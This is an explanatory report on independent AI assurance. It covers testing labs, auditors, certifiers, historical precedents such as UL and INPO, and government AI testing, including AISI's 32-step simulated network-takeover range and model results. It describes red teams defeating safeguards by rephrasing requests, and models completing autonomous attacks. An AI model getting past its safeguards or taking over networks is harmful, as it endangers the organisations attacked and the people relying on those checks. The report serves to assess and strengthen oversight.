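# Testing laboratories, red-team networks and certification bodies for AI: what independent assurance needs to work

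## What is AI assurance, and which institutions supply it?

AI assurance means gathering evidence that a claim about an AI system, or about the company behind it, is true, and reporting the result in a form others can rely on. Most of the claims come from frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, contain the models that have them, and report failures. Government testing laboratories, independent evaluators and red teams (testers who deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules), auditors, and certification bodies can check these promises from outside. Accreditation bodies check the organizations that do this work. Incident-reporting channels cover what goes wrong afterwards.

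Comparable institutions have checked electrical goods, aircraft and company accounts for decades, but they are new to AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market. They would still be needed if more information were published, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Someone has to examine the confidential evidence and report on it, and the public needs grounds for believing the report.

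### Who is checking

Much of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from conformity assessment, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defines in its standard ISO/IEC 17000 as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A company that checks its own product carries out a first-party check. A buyer, or anyone else with a user's interest in the product, carries out a second-party check. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

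ISO counts a check as first-party if the company controls the work, even when an outside consultant does it. Government laboratories are harder to classify. ISO lists regulators among its examples of second parties because they represent users, but writers on AI, including Brundage and colleagues, usually treat government testers as third parties. The label matters less than whether the laboratory has an interest in the result. Governments also buy AI, and a state laboratory is not wholly disinterested when ministries of the same government are waiting for the product.

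ISO also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An evaluator with its own board and offices could be independent and still have trouble being impartial if one large developer is its main customer.

### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

An electric kettle shows how the activities differ. A laboratory tests it by measuring a characteristic, such as how hot the handle gets, according to a set procedure. An inspector examines the kettle and decides, partly on professional judgement, whether it meets the requirements. An auditor collects information from records, interviews and observation to determine how far the facts match requirements written beforehand, and may audit the factory's way of working instead of the kettle. A certification body then issues a formal third-party statement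 that the product, system or organisation meets a named standard. When the manufacturer issues a statement like this about its own kettle, ISO calls it a declaration.

An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent and impartial. UKAS is the UK's national accreditation body.

Each kind of body has its own standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 family. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a slide deck from an accreditation body, lists them: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17065 for product certifiers, 17021-1 for management system certifiers and 17011 for accreditation bodies. ISO writes these standards but, according to its *Conformity assessment* page, does not certify anyone.

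ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, such as a kettle, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, such as the way the kettle factory is run. The difference matters for AI because a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI work and not the AI product itself.

AI testing should also adopt the ISO/IEC 17025 requirement that, when a customer wants a pass or fail result, the laboratory apply a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. To report an AI model as "below the danger threshold", a laboratory would need to estimate the uncertainty of its measurement and then apply such a rule.

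AI researchers usually say "evaluation" where ISO would say "test." An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for a broader activity, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

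### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and states the conclusion positively, as an opinion that the accounts give a fair picture. This assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor can still miss a carefully concealed fraud. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that do not fit, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

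For an AI model, there is a large gap between reporting that testing found nothing alarming and stating that the model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator can honestly make the first claim after a week of testing the finished model through the same interface that customers use. To make the second, the evaluator would need to know that the tests drew out the model's best performance and that the company released the same model it had submitted for testing. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for audits of frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels.

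### What there is to check

Auditors need criteria, and for frontier AI these are mostly documents that the companies wrote themselves. Many of these documents stem from a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the text that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

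The commitments were voluntary and gave companies discretion over outside checks. Companies were to consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped assess whether they followed their own frameworks.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies had published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the frameworks committed them to do. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one.

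The researchers, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, for a total of 780 scores. They gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

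Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51% by taking the best score that any company reached on each criterion. On governance the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%, so good provisions exist but few companies have copied them. On risk analysis the ceiling in the study's tables was only 28%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

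Many of the gaps would stop an auditor early:

- Most companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining what counts as meaningful. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds.
- No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.
- All twelve scored zero on a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.
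- G42, an Emirati company, promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual ones but confined them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

These scores measure how specific the documents are, not how safe the companies are, because they don't account for broken promises or for precautions a company hasn't written down. Other raters, who also look at research output and model documentation, rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the rating project AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework used in the study. The peer ceiling probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because the highest of twelve judgement-based scores is likely to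 be a generous one.

The main finding still holds because readers can confirm it in the documents themselves, which on many points are too vague for an outsider to find a breach. This vagueness now matters legally, since California's SB-53 allows a large developer to be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a commitment qualified by "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

### One claim, followed through the institutions

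Governments have a stake in whether a claim like "this model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon" is true. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, with biological and chemical weapons among the examples, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Someone has to define the claim's terms before anyone can check it. A novice could be a person with no scientific training or a graduate in physics. Help has to be measured against a baseline, presumably what the same person could do with a search engine. "Significant" needs a number. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do in a threat scenario, from risk thresholds, which put a figure on the likelihood or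 severity of the outcome. The example is a capability claim, so it leaves open how many people would try and how many other obstacles would stop them.

The claim could also mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards block its release. A tester would check the first by turning the safeguards off and the second by attacking them.

A developer's staff can test the model before release, with safeguards off, as often as they like. They might recruit volunteers without laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, set everyone a harmless task that calls for similar skills, and compare the results. A large difference would refute the claim, but a small trial can easily miss one. If none of 20 volunteers with the model succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.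 Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 volunteers with the model and no successes. The trial will also not persuade a reader who distrusts the company, because the developer wants to ship the product it is judging. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

Government laboratories have no sales to lose, and some may have information about weapons programmes that companies are not allowed to have. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues in tests before release, and the developers then addressed them. Outside testers can therefore catch problems that a developer missed, although nobody can count the problems that both missed. A laboratory's result applies only to the version it received, so its report no longer describes the product if the company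 later retrains the model or loosens a filter. Where a laboratory has to keep its methods secret, the public must trust its findings without being able to check them.

**An outside red team** mostly tests the safeguards. The testers rephrase and disguise their requests, and keep trying until the model complies or their time runs out. A single success counts heavily against the claim, though the company could fairly answer that no novice would have found that route. That answer no longer holds once someone posts the route online. If the testers have no success in two weeks, this shows only that this particular team did not find a way past the safeguards in that time.

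A certification body would compare the evidence with a written requirement and reach one decision, which a hospital or a ministry could use without reading three technical reports. But technical standards for AI systems, and for the people who assure them, were still developing in 2025, and the UK government judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of accrediting assurance firms. A certifier also cannot correct a weak standard, so if the requirement defines "significant" too generously, even an honest certificate will mislead. ISO also notes that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

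ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about results already obtained, such as "our volunteers did no better with the model", from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. The example claim covers everything that novices will do with the model after release, so tests done before release can show only that it is plausible.

An **incident channel** collects evidence from real use, which arrives only after release. A confirmed report that a user got serious help with planning an attack would outweigh any number of reassuring tests. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since people who plan attacks do not file reports. Other industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but with a biological weapon the first accident may be catastrophic. The useful reports are therefore those of near misses, such as a customer stumbling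 on a way past the safeguards or an engineer switching off a filter by mistake.

| Institution | Output | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testers | Test results and a declaration | The company's managers and board; readers of its published reports |
| Government testing laboratory | Test report, often partly confidential | Officials; the developer, which can fix faults before release |
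| Outside evaluator or red team | Findings, including ways around safeguards | The developer; the public, where the company permits publication |
| Auditor | Conclusion on claims and practices, with a stated level of assurance | Boards, investors, insurers, regulators |
| Certification body | Certificate against a named standard | Buyers, insurers, public purchasers |
| Accreditation body | Recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial | Anyone who uses the reports or certificates |
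| Incident channel | Reports of failures and near misses | Developers, governments, other testers |

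## How did other industries build testing and certification?

Older industries built their testing and inspection bodies piece by piece, usually after financial losses. Insurers started ship classification, boiler inspection and electrical testing. American electricity companies created their own inspectorate after a reactor accident, and governments, as buyers of security products, set up schemes to test them. Much of this history comes from the organisations themselves, which are reliable on dates and who paid, but less so on how many lives they saved.

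### Ship classification

Eighteenth-century London insurers had to price voyages by ships they might never see. In 1760 a group of underwriters, brokers, shipowners and merchants who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed the Register Society, according to Lloyd's Register, its modern successor. The Science Museum Group's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping* dates the Society's first printed Register of Ships to 1764. Entries covered details including the timber, the dock that built the ship, the quality of repairs, the depth of cargo and the number of guns, according to a University of Oxford case study. A letter graded the hull and a number from 1 to 4 graded the equipment and rigging, so "A1" meant a ship of the finest quality.

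The courts soon gave shipowners, too, a reason to care about a hull's condition. In 1764 the *Mills Frigate* set out in poor repair, sprang a leak and got no further than St Kitts. According to Lloyd's, the insurance market, the court cases over the claim established that a policy will not pay unless the ship is seaworthy before she leaves shore.

Shipowners disputed the insurers' grading methods in 1797 and published a rival register in 1799. The two registers competed until 1834, when both sides ran short of money and merged them, according to HandyBulk's *Lloyds Register of Shipping*, a short trade history. Insurers and owners had taken 74 years to arrive at a single register that both would use. Shipowners now pay classification societies' fees, and many governments authorise the societies to carry out inspections that shipping treaties require.

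### Boiler inspection

In the 1860s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about every four days. Factory owners called the explosions acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two, according to the insurer HSB. But members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club reasoned that better materials, better design and regular inspection would prevent explosions, as Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* recounts. In 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB).

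Hartford sold boiler insurance and inspection together. It paid when an insured boiler exploded, so a careless inspector could cost his employer money. A private standard grew out of this business. According to Brennan's slide history, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford developed its own specifications in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later.

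In March 1905, a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The state legislature then endorsed a short set of rules, one of which limited cast-iron boilers to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch. In 1911, ASME formed a committee to write a code that every state could use. Its members included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers, so people who would have to follow the code helped to write it. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how some manufacturers still objected to pressure limits and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements.

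ASME published its boiler code in 1915. By then, states with boiler laws had their own stamps, and one official remembered seeing a boiler with 22 of them. State inspectors formed a National Board in 1919 to agree on "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, as Brennan notes, 20,000 boilers bore the Board's stamp and 338 inspectors held its commissions. Eventually 49 of the 50 states wrote parts of the ASME code into law.

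### Underwriters Laboratories

UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), traces the laboratory's origins to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but they turned him down. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, builders had run miles of new wiring through halls of jute and plaster, and the fair's insurers considered refusing cover. They brought Merrill in to inspect the site and then wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections. He afterwards founded the laboratory with insurers' backing.

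William Merrill, the founder of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), started with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The product was asbestos paper, which its maker described as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill confirmed that the paper was fireproof but found that it absorbed moisture. He tested the maker's claims carefully, but neither claim concerned the danger of inhaling the fibres. UL acknowledges in its history that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before people understood that the fibres could kill. A product can pass every test in a standard and still be dangerous in a way that the people who wrote the standard never considered.

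When a laboratory tests only a sample, a manufacturer can submit a good one and then sell something worse. UL began its label service in 1906 to address this. It tested the sample, wrote a handbook for that product, and sent inspectors to the factory to check that later units matched. It also retested appliances at least once a year. In 1916 the average test took a month, and about half of the products passed. Label output rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

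Insurers had paid for much of UL's early work. In 1917 UL separated its finances from theirs and began to rely on fees from manufacturers, an auditee-pays model. The insurers feared being drawn into lawsuits over test results, and Merrill wanted independence from what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. Credit-rating agencies later made a similar change, with worse results. UL had some protection that the agencies lacked. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, and UL refused to act as a consultant to those that failed. Its findings also needed approval from councils with many insurance underwriters on them, and fire insurers would lose money if the label became meaningless.

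Federal law came decades later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, at first named UL and one competitor in its rules. In 1988 it opened testing to any laboratory that met its criteria, and UL now competes with other "nationally recognized testing laboratories".

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By April, eight senior utility executives were coordinating the industry's response, according to a National Academies volume. The President's commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter federal ones. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Bill Lee, president of Duke Power, later explained why: "we're all held hostage by the performance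 of the weakest among us" (reprinted in NEI Insight, an industry newsletter, 1999).

The fullest outside description of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011 and studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and safety culture.

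INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade, and an executive with a plant graded 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. It also expected any utility that left INPO to arrange equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

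From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO could not close the plant itself, but when the owner's response did not satisfy it, it escalated its complaints, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay start-ups, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

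INPO reports in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* that in early 2025 it had 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, and that it expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry that year for short assignments. Since 2014 its staff have monitored plant data continuously as well as making periodic visits, and station leaders now receive a summary of their performance twice a quarter. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades but not take copies. It now receives the evaluation reports, but neither the reports nor the grades are public.

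US reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the commission reported that collective radiation rates had fallen by a factor of six. It concluded only that INPO "does appear" to have helped. Federal regulation and accumulated experience could also explain part of the improvement, and there is no comparison group of American plants without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

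### Security products: FIPS 140 and Common Criteria

People who buy encryption products may not be able to tell good encryption from bad. In 1994 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued FIPS 140-1, a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A year later NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment opened a joint programme to validate these modules. A vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test its module, and government reviewers examine the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. US agencies must use validated cryptography to protect sensitive information, so vendors need a certificate to sell to them for this purpose.

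The programme has slowed, and in recent years vendors have waited more than a year for government review. A certificate covers a particular version of the module on particular platforms, so a vendor that changes the code may have to return to the laboratory. NIST offers a shorter route for repairs to published vulnerabilities, but customers may still have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

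Common Criteria covers whole products, such as operating systems and firewalls. North American and European governments created it in the 1990s by merging their separate schemes, so that vendors would not have to repeat the evaluation in every country. ISO adopted the result in 1999. Private laboratories evaluate the product and a national body certifies it, at one of seven levels that reflect how thorough the evaluation was.

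Each evaluation relies on a document that states what the product protects and against whom. Windows 2000 reached the fourth level in 2002 under requirements that assumed well-managed users without hostile intent. Microsoft kept issuing security patches for it. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who looked only at the level could easily have thought it covered determined attackers.

The standard itself can also be faulty. Laboratories could confirm that a product correctly implemented Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised. In 2013 leaked documents revived suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it.

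### What the cases have in common

| Case | Harm behind it | Founder | Payer | Source of the standard | What forced adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship classification | Losses on unsound ships | Underwriters, brokers, owners and merchants, 1760 | Users of the register; shipowners today | The society's own grades | Insurance terms, later governments | 74 years to a single register |
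| Boiler inspection | Frequent explosions | Hartford Steam Boiler, 1866 | Boiler owners, through premiums | The insurer, then an ASME committee | Insurance, then state law | 49 years to the ASME code |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Electrical fires | Merrill, with insurers' backing, 1894 | Insurers; manufacturers from 1917 | UL and its expert councils | Insurers, later OSHA | 12 years to the label service |
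| INPO | Three Mile Island | Nuclear utilities, 1979 | Utilities, through dues | INPO, with its members | Peer pressure, the insurer, the NRC | 9 months to a founding; 9 years to Peach Bottom |
| FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | Buyers could not judge security themselves | Governments, 1990s | Vendors | Governments, later ISO | Government purchasing rules | About a year from FIPS 140-1 to its validation programme |

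In every case, an outside party wanted the inspection results and could make the company take them seriously. Fire insurers could refuse cover, and federal agencies could buy from a competitor. Technical skill alone was not enough. Merrill had the same idea and training in Boston, but his employers there were not interested.

Insurers also had records of losses, which they used to decide what to inspect and to judge whether inspections saved money. Reactor accidents are too rare for INPO to do the same, so it tracks smaller problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses, on the assumption that a plant with many of them is more likely to have a serious accident.

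Offshore oil shows what can go wrong when the author of a standard has other interests. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist, also wrote safety standards for drilling, and the US Interior Department adopted many of them as regulations. Industry officials told the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the institute's standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. Before the blowout, the US had no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that seals a well. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, stays out of public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power.

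The power to withdraw approval matters even if it is rarely used. The commission's example of a scheme without this power is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's voluntary programme for large investment banks. From 2004, the programme let the banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### How far the comparison holds for AI

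Frontier AI's biggest disadvantage is its lack of loss data on rare accidents. When boilers exploded once every four days, an inspection scheme that halved the number of explosions would have had a measurable effect within a year. If a type of accident happens once a decade, 50 years of records would contain about five accidents without the scheme and two or three with it, and chance could easily explain the difference. The worst outcomes that AI developers test for, such as help with a biological weapon, are rare in this way. More ordinary failures, such as faulty code, wrong medical answers or leaked customer data, happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Something like the UL label could therefore work for everyday AI products well before anyone can show statistically that a safeguard prevents catastrophes. For catastrophes, INPO's practice of tracking lesser events is the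 better precedent, although nobody has yet established which lesser events at an AI company predict a serious one.

AI has many large buyers, including governments, but they don't yet demand a common certification mark. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and decide which AI risks insurers may exclude. That might repeat part of what happened with encryption. But the incentive to demand certification is weaker than it was for fire insurers, who paid for the fires that bad wiring caused. A hospital that buys an AI model suffers if the model gives its doctors bad advice, but it loses no more than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. Buyers will therefore ask for reliability first, and governments will probably have to insist on protection for everybody else.

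The boiler code is only a partial model for AI standards. An inspector can check a 25-pound pressure limit with a gauge, and cast iron behaves the same from one day to the next. Nobody can check a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" that way. It is much easier to specify who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), whether the company keeps usable logs, or how often a filter fails on a fixed set of attacks. An early standard could start with these and expand later, as the boiler code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001.

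Boilers also changed over that time, with welded drums arriving in the 1930s and microprocessor controls spreading in the 1980s, but the code's writers had decades to update it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model, the software around it or both. They propose that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. FIPS 140 shows how slow this can be when done by hand. If certification took a year and a developer changed its model every six weeks, the certificate would cover a model about eight versions old by the time it was issued.

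UL and INPO worked around a similar problem by checking the organisation as well as the item. UL's inspectors went to the factory, and INPO's staff watch data between visits. An AI auditor could likewise examine how a developer decides that a new version is safe to release, sample some of those decisions, and retest the model after large changes. This would still leave a larger gap than factory inspection did, because the inspectors knew what a matching unit looked like, whereas a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer does not expect.

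The power to withdraw approval also exists only in some places. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models. In the United States, companies can release an AI model without the kind of federal licence that a utility needs to run a reactor. An American version of INPO for AI could use peer pressure but would have no regulator like the NRC to back it up, and Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure would not always be enough.

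Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in 1979 in that there are few companies, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them. But INPO relies on borrowed staff who see inside other companies' plants, and AI developers compete on the methods that such visitors would see. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for drilling, oil executives and officials raised the same worry about trade secrets, along with the risk that cooperation might break competition law. The nuclear industry was not always cohesive either. Officials later described each utility before Three Mile Island as an "island unto itself", and the utilities learned to share only after the accident.

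## What can a government testing laboratory do, and what does it need?

A government testing laboratory sells no models, so it can examine several rival developers with less worry about trade secrets than an AI version of INPO would raise. The best-known laboratories are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a much smaller US centre that has had three names since 2023. Both test models by agreement with the companies, whereas the European Commission's AI Office has had a legal right to evaluate models since August 2026.

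### What the state can add

Government testers can ask intelligence agencies which steps in making a nerve agent have defeated the people who tried. A private tester can judge whether a model explains a published method, but it will rarely know where those attempts failed, because the agencies keep that secret. AISI draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community for insight into existing threats. This insight should help AISI choose tasks where a model's help would matter most, although outsiders can't easily check that.

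The state can also write a laboratory's access to models into law, but the UK has not done so. According to AISI, the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. It also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could stop sending models.

A publicly funded laboratory doesn't depend on developers for income, so it can publish an unwelcome result and still pay its staff. But if developers give it access voluntarily, a company that disliked one report could send its next model late or leave less time to test it. Governments also have their own reasons to keep developers happy. OpenAI's memorandum with the UK also covers possible investment in British data centres, and the ministers who want that investment control AISI's budget.

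### The British, American and European bodies

| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Research, and tests of leading models before and after release | Voluntary standards, and tests for national-security risks | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year, before a new increase | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
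| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, across all its AI work |
| Access | By agreement | By agreement | By law, with fines for refusal |
| Publication | Frequent reports, including on its own failures | Halted by August 2026 | Confidentiality rules protect company information |

The US figure comes from Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The gap is about to grow, because in October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase alone is more than the US centre would receive in ten years at its present rate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for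 a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

Most of the money has to go on staff. Testers need to know how to attack a network or handle a pathogen, and also how to get the best performance out of a model. The companies they test want to hire the same people. The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI's testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body.

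How much computing power a laboratory needs of its own depends on what it tests. A closed model usually runs on the developer's machines, so the laboratory mainly needs a large enough usage allowance. It needs its own hardware to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or to study a model's internal workings. AISI has advertised priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Even so, when it and the US centre tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

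### Access by law in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested aren't enough to tell whether the provider is following the rules. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through the model's ordinary programming interface or by further technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

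No British or American laboratory has anything comparable. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so an evaluation may begin only after the public has started using it. Developers often give AISI voluntary access earlier. A legal right to inspect source code is also of little use without people who can run and attack the model. In 2025 the Commission sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical help, including with tests for biological and cyber risks. Hiring contractors is a sensible way for a new office to start, provided its own staff can judge the work.

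### Testing across borders

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July 2026. It holds joint exercises to check whether laboratories in different countries can run the same test and get comparable results. According to AISI, one exercise in 2025 examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

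AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Two honest laboratories with different caps could therefore publish different findings about the same model. The network can agree on a cap, but it cannot make a developer submit to the test.

The UK and the US have cooperated most closely, testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights. One of their tests was a simulated attack on a company network that AISI had built.

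### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's early cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model looks for a weakness in a system and uses it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In February 2025 an AISI researcher explained why the institute was moving on, arguing in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) that public challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A real intruder has to chain many such steps across different machines.

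AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The designers planted the route, so they can count how many steps of it a model completes. This is more informative than a pass or fail result, which would be the same for a model that reaches step 30 and one that gets stuck at step 3. AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models work without human help. In the joint tests, the laboratories tested US closed models with the developers' safeguards off.

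| Model | Test reported | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | Help Net Security |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | Help Net Security |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | – | 11 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |
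| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | CAISI |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the April results, including the first complete attack by any model. The May results appeared in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the July results in the joint assessment published by CAISI (2026). Three months after Anthropic's closed model first completed the attack, a model that anyone would soon be able to download had done it too. A state laboratory can give defenders this kind of warning because it tests everyone's models on the same network.

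The exact success rates deserve less weight. Mythos Preview went from three successes to six between the two reports, but if its true success rate had been 45% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The averages measure progress more steadily, but they depend on the token allowance, because the models were still improving when they reached the limit.

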